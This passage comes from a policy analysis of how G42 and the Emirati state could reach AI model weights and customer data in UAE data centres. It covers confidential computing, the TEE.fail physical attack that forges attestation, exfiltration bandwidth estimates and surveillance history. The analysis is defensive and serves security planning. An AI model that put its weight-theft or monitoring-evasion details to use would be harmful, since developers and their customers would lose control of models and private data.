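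G42 probably adds the most exposure for customers who buy AI services through Core42 and for model weights at Stargate UAE, where G42 may own the chips. It adds the least exposure for a developer that answers Emirati customers' questions from servers in another country.

### What the state could reach without G42

If an American developer bought land in Abu Dhabi, built its own data centre and hired its own technicians, the Emirati state would still control the police, the courts, residence permits and the power supply. It could search the building, order an employee to hand over a customer's files, or secretly recruit someone who worked there. It could also delay a permit until the company cooperated.

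Microsoft already has this kind of exposure. Its staff in the UAE represent 40 nationalities, and many presumably need the state's permission to stay. For some Emirati organisations, it planned to start processing requests to Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, inside the country in 2026. According to *Microsoft brings AI data processing to UAE to boost compliance* (Alomar, 2025), this would keep sensitive information under local jurisdiction. Banks and government agencies want that because Emirati regulators do, but it also makes it easier for an Emirati court to order Microsoft to hand the information over. Microsoft promises local processing only "under normal operations", so some requests may still go abroad.

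Emirati security agencies also know something about how the Copilot service works. Microsoft developed it with G42, the UAE Cyber Security Council and the Dubai Electronic Security Center, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Microsoft to launch local AI data processing for 365 Copilot in UAE*. The two agencies could have asked for a role even if G42 had not been involved.

But a developer that runs its own site has a fair chance of detecting most of what the state can do to it. Its staff would see a police search. An employee who received a secret order might tell head office or leave a trace in records the company keeps abroad, and someone the state tried to recruit might refuse and report it. The developer loses much of that chance when it relies on G42 instead.

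### Three ways to run a data centre in the UAE

| Arrangement | Who controls what | What the state could do anyway | What G42 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site the developer owns and staffs | The developer controls the building, servers and software | Search the site, compel or recruit staff, cut the power | Nothing |
| Microsoft's UAE data centres | Microsoft runs the cloud; G42 develops and owns some of the buildings, resells services and is a large customer | The same | People in the building, possible access to customers' accounts, knowledge of Microsoft's plans |
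| Stargate UAE | G42 builds the site and probably owns it, perhaps including the chips; OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster | The same | People in the building, and possibly ownership and maintenance of the servers |

Microsoft calls the data centres its own, but the buildings may belong to G42. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described Microsoft as running Azure inside G42's data-centre infrastructure, at least where the assurance agreement applies. If so, Microsoft is exposed to its landlord in much the same way as OpenAI will be at Stargate UAE.

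Microsoft has better protection in other respects. It runs the cloud software itself, and under its assurance agreement with G42 they set up a joint compliance committee that is supposed to meet every quarter. In October 2025, Chavez found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE, only the general framework between the two governments.

Microsoft's contract also seems to cover less than its name suggests. Chavez thinks it applies only to Azure systems that Microsoft operates within G42's infrastructure. If G42 bought Microsoft's software and ran it on its own private cloud, the contract's protections might not apply.

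### The routes, and what each one exposes

The amounts in the table are rough judgements based on the companies' known roles. They describe only what G42 adds to the state's existing powers.

| Route | What it mainly exposes | Added by G42 at Microsoft's sites | Added by G42 at Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and maintenance | Control over service; also weights and prompts if the servers' own protections fail | Some | A lot |
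| Staff and contractors | Whatever their accounts can open, usually logs and customer data | Some | A lot, if Khazna's technicians handle the servers |
| Administrator rights and keys | Prompts, outputs and logs | A lot for Core42's customers | Depends on who sells the service |
| Core42's sovereign-cloud controls | Prompts, outputs, logs and some control over service | A lot for Core42's customers | None announced |
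| Commercial information | The developer's plans and bargaining position | Some | Some |
| Large-customer privileges | Influence over service | Little | Little |

#### The building and its maintenance

A data centre needs constant work on its power, cooling and fire systems. A developer running its own site would choose the maintenance firms, escort their technicians and keep the entry records. The state could still send an inspector, but the inspector would have to go through the developer's staff to get in.

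In a G42 building, Khazna's employees probably do this work, and they may also watch the cameras and control the doors. If so, a single manager might be able to let a visitor in and delete the record of the visit.

A technician who removed a disk from a server might be unable to read it, because data centres normally encrypt their disks. But the chips need weights and prompts unencrypted while they are running, and what an intruder could get from them depends on the servers' built-in protections. Chavez notes that Microsoft has considered a "vault within a vault", which would isolate the best chips and weights both physically and in software. This would help a lot if only Microsoft could open the inner vault, even when the cooling inside it failed.

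Ownership of the chips is probably the most important difference between Microsoft's sites and Stargate UAE. A company that owns its servers can refuse to let anyone else open them, and can destroy a faulty part so that nobody can examine it. If G42 owns the chips that OpenAI uses, it has an ordinary commercial reason to ask to inspect them, repair them or take them back, though OpenAI could limit its rights to do so by contract.

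As the data center's landlord, G42 can also interrupt the service. The state could do so without G42 by cutting the site's power, but its role would be obvious. G42 could instead cause a cooling failure, which would be easier to pass off as an accident.

#### Staff and contractors

The state could pressure almost anyone who lives in the UAE, including a developer's own employees. G42's staff are easier to use because their managers can give them a task without pressuring them. A Core42 support engineer whose manager asked for a copy of some logs might not realise the request was unusual.

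How much local staff add to a developer's exposure depends on their jobs. Very few people need to be able to copy a model's weights, and they don't have to live in the UAE. A developer can give that access only to staff in its home country and limit local technicians to replacing broken parts. It's harder to keep customer support out of the UAE, because a bank with a broken service wants help from someone who can look at its account. Local staff are therefore probably a bigger risk to customers' data than to weights.

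Some of Core42's engineers may also have formal duties to the Emirati state. In September 2026, Core42 agreed with the UAE Cyber Security Council to develop a cloud for Secret and Top-Secret government work, according to The Datatech Times' *Core42 and UAE Cyber Security Council sign sovereign AI cloud MoU* (2026). People who work on such systems usually need a security clearance. Core42 could keep these engineers away from its commercial customers, and a developer should ask whether it does.

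#### Administrator rights and keys

An administrator can create new users, decide who may open which files and sometimes switch off logging. At its own site, the developer would choose the administrators. To use these powers, the state would have to compel one of them, and a copy of the logs kept outside the country would probably show what that person did.

Cloud resellers often have administrator rights over the accounts they sell so that they can fix problems. If Core42 has such rights over a bank's account, it may be able to open the bank's stored conversations or give someone else access to them. The contracts that define Core42's rights aren't public and may differ between customers.

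G42's rights as a reseller shouldn't give it access to the weights of OpenAI's models. A company that uses an OpenAI model on Azure can send it questions but can't download it, and neither can a reseller that manages the company's account. G42's role as a reseller is therefore a much bigger problem for Microsoft's customers than for OpenAI's trade secrets.

Core42 also offers customers hardware outside Azure that stores their encryption keys, and lets them manage the keys themselves. In Fast Company Middle East's *How Core42 is powering digital sovereignty in the UAE*, a Core42 executive presented this as one way of building national control into every layer of the cloud. The arrangement could help keep Microsoft out of a customer's files, but whether it also keeps Core42 out depends on who runs the hardware.

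#### Core42's sovereign-cloud controls

Core42 sells government bodies and regulated companies a product called Insight, which helps them use Azure without breaking Emirati rules. Microsoft describes it as Core42's intellectual property, with a library of policies, continuous monitoring and alerts. Core42 says Insight also monitors customers' encryption. Gulf News' *With AI and data explosion, creating ‘sovereign cloud’ is the key* reported that it had already helped more than 30 clients move critical systems.

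Insight can do most of this without reading anyone's files, but it has to know how a customer has set up its systems, including where the customer has made mistakes. That information would be very useful to an intelligence service looking for an easy target. Without Core42, the state could ask the customer for a compliance report, but the report would go out of date, and the customer would know it had handed it over.

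A newer product, Compass One, may bring Core42 closer to users' conversations with AI models. Williams (2026) reported in *Core42 previews Compass One, a sovereign AI runtime to govern where models* that Core42 had developed it with Microsoft's engineers. Compass One will examine each request to an AI model and decide where to send it based on cost, speed and the customer's policies.

Software that routes requests this way usually handles their text, at least briefly. Compass One could therefore put Core42 between a customer and a model that runs in another country, where the Emirati state would otherwise have trouble reaching the model. Whoever sets the routing rules could also have some control over the service, for instance by blocking certain questions or sending them to a weaker model. Before using Compass One, a customer would want to know whether it stores the text and who can change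 the rules.

Core42 also has a system called Greenshield for governments that keep their data abroad. G42 (2026) said Greenshield would govern identity and access, data handling, security and "auditability". One company would therefore help decide who can see the data and also run the system for checking who has seen it.

#### Shareholder and commercial information

Microsoft bought shares in G42, so shareholder information goes mainly to Microsoft. But as a supplier, G42 needs to know how much space and power Microsoft wants, and as a reseller, it knows which customers want which services.

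The joint compliance committee reviews risks and how well both companies are meeting their obligations, so G42's members may learn which protections are weak. Microsoft could reduce this problem by keeping some findings to itself, but that would make the committee less useful.

Even without G42, the state would learn some of Microsoft's plans from applications for permits and electricity, and Emirati funds could buy shares in AI developers. Chavez warns that American companies that depend on Gulf money could act differently on governance or human rights to keep their funding and markets. Owning shares wouldn't normally give a fund access to weights or prompts, but it might make a developer less willing to refuse other requests from the state.

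#### Large-customer privileges

The Abu Dhabi government is a big enough customer to ask any supplier for special treatment. According to Microsoft and Core42 (2025), its planned cloud should be able to process more than 11 million digital interactions a day between government bodies, residents and businesses. Customers of this size often get their own support engineers, detailed security briefings and early versions of products, and they can threaten to switch suppliers.

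G42 adds little here, because the state has the money and the contracts regardless. But G42 may make it harder for a developer to keep track of what the state knows. Government officials could ask about some parts of a system's design as customers, while G42's engineers ask about other parts as suppliers. Each answer might be harmless on its own, and the developer might not notice that the same leadership could combine them.

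### Why shared control is worse than one weak barrier

Many of these routes lead to barriers that G42 controls. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why that matters.

Imagine that three barriers protect a model's weights. Door checks keep unauthorised people out of the server hall, a monitoring system raises the alarm if someone gets in, and encryption protects the weights if nobody responds. Suppose each barrier fails 10% of the time, and that one failing makes the others no more likely to fail. The chance that all three fail is

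0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that one authority stands behind both the doors and the monitoring. If it has let someone in, it will probably also make sure that no alarm goes off. So the monitoring fails 80% of the time once the doors have failed, while the encryption still fails 10% of the time. The chance that all three fail becomes

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

That is eight times as high, even though the doors and the encryption are as good as before. If the barriers were independent and the encryption became twice as likely to fail, the result would only rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. A developer would have to cut the encryption's failure rate from 10% to 1.25% to make up for the shared control.

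Ordinary testing might not reveal the problem. If the monitoring failed in about 2% of the cases where the doors held, it could still fail only 10% of the time overall. An auditor who tested the doors one day and the monitoring another would record 10% for each and conclude the site was as safe as one with independent barriers. To find the difference, the auditor would have to ask who can give orders to the people who run both.

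A developer should worry even more about what happens once the authority has decided to open the doors. If the barriers were independent, the chance that the monitoring and the encryption both failed would then be 1%. With shared control, it is 8%. If the authority also controlled the encryption, so that it too failed 80% of the time, the chance would be 64%.

Real failure rates are unknown, and a state wouldn't try at random, because it could wait for a good moment and learn from earlier attempts. The calculation also makes a site that a developer runs alone look safer than it is, because the host state has some power over everyone who works there. But the state would have to pressure people whose employer wants them to resist, and it might have to pressure the guards separately from whoever watched the monitoring system from abroad.

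At Stargate UAE, G42 could plausibly control both the doors and much of the monitoring, through Khazna and the Regulated Technology Environment, and buying better doors wouldn't change that. The cheapest improvement may be to remove G42's control over one of the two, for instance by sending every alarm and door record straight to OpenAI in California.

### How G42 could make a developer safer

There are decent arguments that a partner lowers a developer's exposure, especially when the threat comes from someone other than the Emirati leadership.

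A partner like G42 gives a developer a company it can bring legal claims against. Foreign states are often immune from lawsuits, and a company that sued the Emirati government in the country's own courts would be unlikely to win. Microsoft can instead take G42 to arbitration in London. This possibility somewhat deters G42's managers, who would have to explain a public defeat to other investors, but it deters the state much less.

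A powerful patron can also protect a developer from other officials. The UAE has federal ministries, seven emirates and several security bodies, any of which might make demands of a foreign data centre. A developer with no patron would have to deal with each of them, perhaps without knowing which demands were lawful. If a police force asked OpenAI for a customer's conversations, OpenAI could call G42, and few officials would want a dispute with Sheikh Tahnoon.

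This protection is probably real, and for an ordinary business it might outweigh the loss of privacy to one official. It would reduce clumsy or corrupt requests from lower-ranking officials. But it works because the patron outranks the other agencies, so it doesn't protect the developer from the patron himself. It also makes his access more valuable, because a rival agency that wanted something might have to get it through him.

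The last argument is that G42 has a lot to lose. It needs American chips, and its business increasingly depends on foreigners trusting it with sensitive data. When G42 announced Greenshield, it also introduced "Digital Embassies", a framework that would let foreign governments keep their data in another country while their own laws still applied to it. A government would be unlikely to sign up if it learned that G42 had copied an American company's files for the Emirati security services.

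This seems the best of the three arguments. A state-owned building contractor with no foreign customers would have much less reason to behave well. But G42 would lose its foreign customers only if somebody discovered the access and made it public, and G42's position makes discovery less likely. The incentive to behave well is also weaker for a few files than for a major model, since the state might reasonably think nobody would notice that the files had been taken.

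One idea in Digital Embassies would help AI developers more than any of this. G42 says they rest on agreements between governments that define whose law applies before any data moves. The Emirati state would thus make a promise directly to the other government, instead of leaving it to G42. Developers could ask Washington to negotiate something similar for model weights and customer data.

These points suggest that G42 makes a developer safer from minor officials, local criminals and perhaps Chinese spies, but makes it easier for the top of the Emirati security establishment to reach the developer's systems. That may well be a good trade for a company that stores ordinary business records in the country. It is a worse one for a company that stores the weights of a leading AI model there, because its main worry is a capable state, and the partnership gives the Emirati state easier access.

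### Developers that never chose G42

Some developers have no contract with G42, but their models reach Emirati customers through Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest case. Its exposure depends mostly on whether Claude runs on chips in the UAE or Microsoft sends customers' requests elsewhere.

#### Claude probably runs abroad

When Microsoft described what its chips in the UAE were for, it seemed to imply that copies of Claude's weights were in the country. Its later technical documentation suggests they probably weren't.

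In June 2026 Microsoft offered Claude to Azure customers from only two regions, in the eastern United States and Sweden. In both, it was available only as a "global" service, which means Microsoft didn't guarantee where requests would be processed. When the service became generally available in mid-2026, Microsoft let customers choose between global processing and processing inside the United States, but gave them no option to keep processing inside the Emirates.

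Microsoft has also excluded Claude from its sovereign clouds and from its promises to process Copilot requests within a customer's country. An Emirati organisation that pays for local Copilot processing therefore has no guarantee of it when Copilot uses Claude.

The evidence isn't conclusive. Users quoted in InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) pointed out that under global processing, the work can happen anywhere. That might include the UAE if Microsoft put Claude on its chips there without advertising it. But the simplest way to reconcile the two accounts is that applications such as Copilot run on Microsoft's chips in the UAE and call Claude in another country.

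According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, Anthropic itself operates the models on Azure and processes the data. Microsoft would therefore find it hard to install Claude in an Abu Dhabi building without Anthropic's knowledge. Customers can also choose a version that runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026).

#### Some OpenAI models run locally

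OpenAI has less control over its models on Azure. InfoQ explains that Microsoft operates those models, so OpenAI has to rely on Microsoft to protect the weights and decide which technicians can access them.

In June 2026 Microsoft let customers reserve capacity in its UAE North region for six OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, o1 and o3-mini. All processing for this reserved capacity took place inside the region, so copies of the models' weights must have been there. Customers in UAE North could also order newer models, including GPT-5.5, but only as a global service that might run elsewhere.

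This arrangement sensibly excluded the more valuable weights from any promise to process data locally. It did less for customers' privacy, because Microsoft keeps stored data in the customer's chosen part of the world even when the processing happens abroad. Conversations that a company saves may therefore still be in the Middle East.

OpenAI has since brought newer models into the country through its own services. In August 2026 it began letting eligible organisations have ChatGPT's processing done on chips in the UAE, at first only with GPT-5.2, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. By October the options were GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. By late November, about three months after the launch, they had grown to the whole GPT-5.6 family, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*.

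OpenAI doesn't name the building. It probably started somewhere other than Stargate UAE, which tbreak connected with the launch, because the first two buildings there were only entering commissioning in December. It could be using a Microsoft site, an Oracle site or an older Khazna data centre, and G42's access would differ in each.

For organisations that choose to store their data in the UAE, OpenAI keeps conversations, uploaded files and saved memories there, along with the backups. It may keep login records and some other account information abroad. A local insider might be able to copy a conversation but would find it harder to erase the evidence stored in another country.

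#### What a cloud distributor can't keep away from G42

If Claude runs outside the UAE, Anthropic has little reason to worry that the Emirati state will get its weights from a G42 building, but its customers are still exposed. A bank in Dubai that buys Claude through an Azure account managed by Core42 has to send its questions from that account, and probably saves some of the answers there. Anthropic can agree not to keep prompts after answering them, but the bank's own systems would still hold copies.

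Anthropic can't fix this alone, because it didn't choose the reseller and may not know who manages the account. It could ask Microsoft which resellers can read customers' stored conversations. It could also insist that Microsoft get its permission before installing Claude's weights in the UAE, if their contract doesn't already require that.

Customers, however, may want their data processed locally. InfoQ quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, doesn't allow Claude through Microsoft because it can't be sure that the processing stays in Europe. Emirati banks and ministries could likewise require processing to stay in the UAE. Anthropic would then have to give up those sales or put its weights in the UAE, in a data center that may well belong to G42.

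## Which technical protections would hold against the partner and the state behind it?

In May 2024, Brad Smith acknowledged that Microsoft couldn't yet encrypt a model's weights while they were in use, and he thought the promising methods were at least a year away. Free Malaysia Today reported that Microsoft was instead considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre for the AI chips and weights, with tight limits on who could enter.

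Chip makers have since built much of the protection Smith was waiting for. It works well against hackers and curious administrators, but the makers don't promise that it will stop someone who can take a server apart. G42's technicians may be able to do that at Stargate UAE, and the Emirati state could do it at any site in the country. A developer's most dependable defence against the state is therefore to keep its best weights out of the UAE.

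### What has become available

Confidential computing confines the decrypted weights of a running model to protected hardware, where even the machine's administrator can't read them with normal tools.

Some of this existed when Smith spoke. Nvidia had opened the feature on its H100 chips to general users by February 2024, according to the version history in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). But a leading model is too big for one GPU (the type of processor that runs most AI models), and data travelling directly between H100s stayed unencrypted. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts this data, for up to eight GPUs working together.

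The protection also has little effect on performance when the software is well configured. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared models running on the same server with the protection on and off. The protection slowed well-configured models by about 1–3% and training by 10–13%, while poorly configured software lost 30–40% of its performance. The paper didn't test whether the protection could withstand an attack.

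Stargate UAE may not get the full benefit of confidential computing. Its GB300 systems combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's Grace processor, but Nertney and Mandakolathur list only Intel and AMD processors as suitable for confidential computing. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents protection for a whole rack of chips as a feature of the company's newer Vera Rubin systems. OpenAI should find out which protections its chips in Abu Dhabi support before relying on them.

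### How confidential computing protects a model

Suppose OpenAI wants to run a model in Abu Dhabi on hardware that supports the feature. Under the design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), it would go roughly like this:

1. OpenAI encrypts the weights at home and sends the encrypted file to Abu Dhabi. Anyone who copies the file there can't read it.
2. The server starts up. Each GPU contains an identity key from the factory and runs only firmware, its built-in control software, that Nvidia has signed. The server's main processor sets up a protected area that its owner can't look into.
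3. The hardware produces a signed report of which chips and software are running, a process called attestation. The protected area sends the report to OpenAI's key server outside the UAE, along with a one-time public key.
4. The key server checks the signatures and compares the software with an approved list. If everything matches, it sends back the key to the weights, encrypted so that only that protected area can open it.
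5. The protected area decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted link. They are readable only inside the protected memory of the processor and the GPUs, as Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* explains.

Each stage depends on assumptions about three parties.

| Stage | The chip maker | Firmware and other software | The person beside the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving identity | Made an honest chip and kept its signing keys secret | Has no flaw that lets someone alter the startup process | Can't extract the hardware's secret keys |
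| Releasing the key | Warns developers quickly about stolen keys | Is on the approved list only if it is safe and up to date | Can't pass off another machine as the approved one |
| Running the model | Left no hidden way to read the memory | Doesn't leak the weights | Can't read data inside the chips or on the connections between them |

The assumptions about the chip maker seem fairly safe here, since the Emirati state would find it much harder to corrupt Nvidia than to reach a server in Abu Dhabi. But they are hard to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

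A developer has more control over the software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the data-centre operator alone builds the program that loads the weights, the developer can't be sure the operator hasn't added a way to steal them. The developer and the operator can each build the program from the same source code and check that the results match. The developer also has to remove old versions from the approved list, or an attacker could run one with a known flaw and request the key that decrypts the weights.

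### When the attacker holds the hardware

The weakest assumptions are those about people with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached a device to a server's memory. The attack cost under $1,000 using second-hand equipment (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). The researchers obtained a secret key that Intel's hardware uses to prove its identity, and could then make an unprotected machine look protected. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own.

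Such an attacker could use a forged report to get a key server in California to send the key to a machine whose owner could read everything on it. Chuang and colleagues didn't test the systems of OpenAI or Microsoft, which may have extra checks. But their attack required physical access to the server and control of its basic software, and an operating partner could have both.

The vendors mostly reply that they never promised to stop such physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position that these attacks are out of scope. Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix, according to SC Media, and Intel told the researchers that a software update couldn't repair its current processors.

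Nvidia's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the company aims to stop "basic" physical attacks, including devices that read data on memory connections, but not "sophisticated" ones. Yet Nvidia relies on Intel or AMD to protect the server's main memory, and neither chipmaker promises to stop such devices. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide to running a developer's model on someone else's premises, lists physical attack among the things the design doesn't cover.

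The security expert Bruce Schneier rejected this defence, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against" (Schneier (2025), *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). The defence is reasonable for ordinary clouds, where the main danger is remote hacking and the operator would ruin its business by tampering with customers' servers. It is weaker for a developer in Abu Dhabi, who wants the protection largely because they don't fully trust the operator.

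Chuang and colleagues suggest, as partial remedies, checking that a server is in a secure building or accepting only particular processors known to be in one. A location check wouldn't help much if a Khazna manager let the attacker in. A list of approved processors could help if the developer's own staff had installed them and guarded them ever since.

### What the guidance says about state attackers

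RAND, an American research institute, published the standard reference on securing model weights in 2024. It identified 38 ways to attack weights and defined five levels of security, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. For the top two levels, which deal with capable state attackers, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, but only with protection against physical attack. The commercial chips described here don't clearly provide that protection.

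Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a newer draft standard for the top security level, reaches a similar judgement. It notes that Blackwell depends on the main processor for some of its protection and that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they cover. It calls for GPUs that resist tampering wherever they hold unencrypted data, possibly by erasing the data when they detect an intruder. The task force behind the draft wants to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029.

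Others also consider these protections unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security most needed. Confidential computing for key parts of AI systems came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth.

Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion to spend over several years. The UAE may not be able to mount such an operation against a site in Texas, but it wouldn't need to against a site on its own territory. For instance, the draft standard requires someone to respond to certain alarms within five minutes, and in Abu Dhabi that person would probably be a local guard or police officer. A building that meets the standard could therefore be much less secure in the UAE than in the United States.

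### Simpler measures

#### Keep the strongest weights abroad

A developer can decide which weights to send by asking what the state would gain from stealing them. The state would gain little from a model no better than one it could download for free. An older commercial model is worth more, but its value falls as better models come out, so a developer might accept some risk of its theft.

Developers should keep their newest models in their home country, especially those with dangerous capabilities. The same applies to unreleased models, unfinished training runs and versions with fewer safety restrictions, which an intelligence service would want. A developer can still serve Emirati customers from another country, as Anthropic probably does. This means losing customers who insist on local processing, but for the most capable models that loss is usually acceptable.

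#### Hold the keys abroad

The developer also has to choose who holds the keys that decrypt the weights. A cloud company's own key service is convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the cloud company could then decrypt the weights. Someone who took over the developer's administrator account could too. If G42 held the keys, encryption would offer hardly any protection against G42.

A key server that the developer runs outside the UAE is safer, but it is harder to build well and needs a secure connection to Abu Dhabi. RAND recommends keeping the most sensitive keys inside protected hardware. A developer could get some of that benefit by running its key server on protected hardware abroad, and could connect the server only when a model needs to start.

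Keys held abroad would be particularly useful in an evacuation. Before its staff left, OpenAI could shut down the machines, which would destroy the temporary keys protecting their memory. It could then withhold the weights' key until its staff had returned and inspected the hardware. Anyone who entered in the meantime would find only encrypted files. While a model is running, however, both the key and the readable weights are in Abu Dhabi.

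#### Staff the inner vault

Smith's "vault within a vault" would let G42 maintain the building's power and cooling while the developer's own employees handled the servers. Thiergart and colleagues would require at least two authorised people to be present at all times and to escort everyone else, including suppliers' repair staff.

The state could still force its way in or pressure those employees, but asking a Khazna manager would no longer be enough. The draft standard also leaves open how to vet foreign nationals and staff in overseas offices.

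#### Limit outbound traffic

A model's weights are much larger than its answers, so a developer can limit how much data leaves the servers without interrupting the service. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce this limit, because an intruder could change one set in software.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, and a group of servers sends 10,000 users 200 bytes of text per second each. The group needs to send

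10,000 × 200 bytes = 2 megabytes per second.

Over a 100-gigabit connection, a thief could copy the weights in 80 seconds. If each group of machines were limited to 2 megabytes per second, copying them from one group would take almost six days and use all the capacity its customers needed. A thief who took only 1% of that capacity to avoid notice would need about 580 days. But a big site has many groups, and a thief who took a different part of the weights from each of 100 groups would again need only about six days. The developer therefore also has to watch total traffic across the site.

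The limit does not stop someone from removing hardware from the building, and it works only if the developer controls the equipment that enforces it.

#### Bring in outside inspectors

The draft standard recommends inspecting important hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. This could reveal a modified server, but it probably wouldn't reveal that someone had attached a device and removed it before the inspection. The Emirati state could also delay the inspectors at the border while someone removed evidence of tampering.

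### How the measures compare

The ratings in the table are judgements about how well each measure would protect model weights from each party. "Strong" means the measure would probably stop the party, "some" means it would slow the party down or help expose it, and "weak" means it would make little difference.

| Measure | Chinese customer in disguise | G42 employee acting alone | Emirati state with G42's help |
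|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest weights kept abroad | Weak: can try to hack servers in any country | Strong: has nothing to copy | Strong: would have to break in abroad, where G42 has no special access |
| Confidential computing on current chips | Strong: can't read the model's memory from another account, unless the software has a flaw | Some: administrators can't read the weights, but a skilled technician alone with a server might | Weak: can tamper with the hardware, which vendors don't promise to prevent |
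| Keys held abroad | Some: can't read a stolen file, but might attack a running model | Some: can't open copied files, but a running server already has the key | Some: can't restart the model without approval, but can attack it while it runs |
| Inner vault with the developer's staff | Weak: doesn't need to enter the building | Strong: can't reach the servers without an escort | Some: can force its way in, but the developer would probably find out |
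| Outbound traffic limit | Some: would need long enough that the developer might notice | Some: can't copy the weights quickly, but might remove hardware | Weak: can seize the hardware or bypass the limit |
| Outside inspection | Weak: leaves no mark on the hardware | Some: risks leaving evidence of tampering | Weak: can delay inspectors and remove the evidence |

None of these measures stops a Chinese customer from using a model under a false name or training another model on its answers. Customer identity checks, such as those in G42's Regulated Technology Environment, are meant to prevent this.

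Against the state, the measures work better together. If a model has to run in Abu Dhabi, a staffed vault makes it hard to tamper with the servers secretly, which addresses the main weakness of confidential computing. The developer can then use keys held abroad to cut off the site once the vault's staff raise the alarm. That may be enough to protect an older model, but the state might decide that a developer's best model was worth an open confrontation, and the alarm could come too late.

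### Customers' data needs different protection

A limit on outbound traffic would delay the theft of a terabyte of weights, but it wouldn't stop anyone from copying a bank's chat logs, which might fit in a single email. Keeping the weights abroad wouldn't protect those logs unless they were kept abroad too.

Confidential computing can protect a customer's question while the model answers it. In the strongest version that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the customer's own software checks the hardware's report and encrypts the question so that only the protected area can decrypt it. G42 could then carry the traffic but not read it, as long as nobody had tampered with the hardware.

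But Nvidia warns that its design doesn't stop an application from recording the data it handles. A Core42 administrator with access to a bank's saved conversations could read them without attacking a chip. The bank would be safer if it saved as little as possible and kept the encryption keys for the rest where neither Core42 nor the bank's own cloud administrators in the UAE could use them.

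## How likely is the UAE to use such access?

The Emirati state could probably reach a model or a customer's files in a data centre on its own territory if it tried hard enough. No public evidence shows that it has taken model weights or customer data from an American AI developer, but there is a fair amount of evidence that Emirati intelligence has used technology companies to spy on people. Two of those companies had links to G42 or its chief executive, Peng Xiao.

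The UAE also depends heavily on American chips and weapons, which gives it good reason not to steal a leading model's weights. It has much less reason to avoid reading one dissident's conversations, because Washington would probably do little in response. Secretly accessing particular people's data therefore seems considerably more likely than stealing weights.

### ToTok

ToTok, a free messaging and calling app, became very popular in the UAE in 2019. Calls on WhatsApp and Skype don't work there, and most residents are foreigners who want to phone home. That December, The New York Times' *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It’s Secretly a Spy Tool* reported that the Emirati government used ToTok to try to track its users' conversations, movements and relationships. The newspaper cited its own investigation and American officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment.

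Apple and Google removed ToTok from their app stores, and Google cited a "policy issue", according to DW's *ToTok app 'spying tool' for UAE* (2019). Google restored the app in January 2020 and removed it again the next month.

Wardle (2019), in *Mass Surveillance, is an (un)Complicated Business*, analyzed the iPhone version of ToTok and found that it did only what it claimed to do, with no malware or backdoor. If users gave permission, the app uploaded their whole address book and sent their exact location to a weather service, but many ordinary apps do similar things. He couldn't tell whether ToTok encrypted messages so that the company couldn't read them.

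Wardle's analysis shows that a government wouldn't have needed to hack anyone's phone to spy on users, because they were already sending their data to the company. It doesn't prove that anyone did spy on them, since an app's code can't show who reads the data once it reaches the company's servers. Chatbot users also send their data to a company, and that data is often more private.

G42's link to ToTok is better documented than the spying. Abu Dhabi company records listed G42 as the app's only registered shareholder, according to Associated Press' *Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok*, though the app's co-founder said there was another substantial investor. Bill Marczak, a researcher who studies Emirati surveillance, found people close to Sheikh Tahnoon throughout the corporate structure. He identified G42's only listed director as the public relations manager of the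 sheikh's office. The sheikh's adopted son was the sole director of the company that published the iPhone app.

The Senate Banking Democrats say Xiao himself ran the app, citing the Times's 2023 investigation of G42. The company records show only that G42, which he led, held the shares.

ToTok's co-founder, Giacomo Ziani, said in a video, "We are not linked to any government," according to Fox Business' *ToTok co-founder pushes back after accusations app is UAE spy tool*. He told the Associated Press that ToTok didn't collect conversations and that he knew of no ties to Sheikh Tahnoon. Emirati authorities said they "prohibit any kind of data breach and unlawful interception", which wouldn't rule out interception that Emirati law allows.

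### DarkMatter and Project Raven

From 2016, DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity company that hired former American spies, ran a hacking operation called Project Raven for the Emirati government. Reuters revealed the operation in January 2019 in an investigation that also ran in Geo News as *Inside the UAE's secret hacking team of American mercenaries*. Its main source was Lori Stroud, who had worked for the US National Security Agency and then for Raven. She and other Americans on the project said it had targeted Americans. Stroud described her employer as "a foreign intelligence agency who is targeting US persons".

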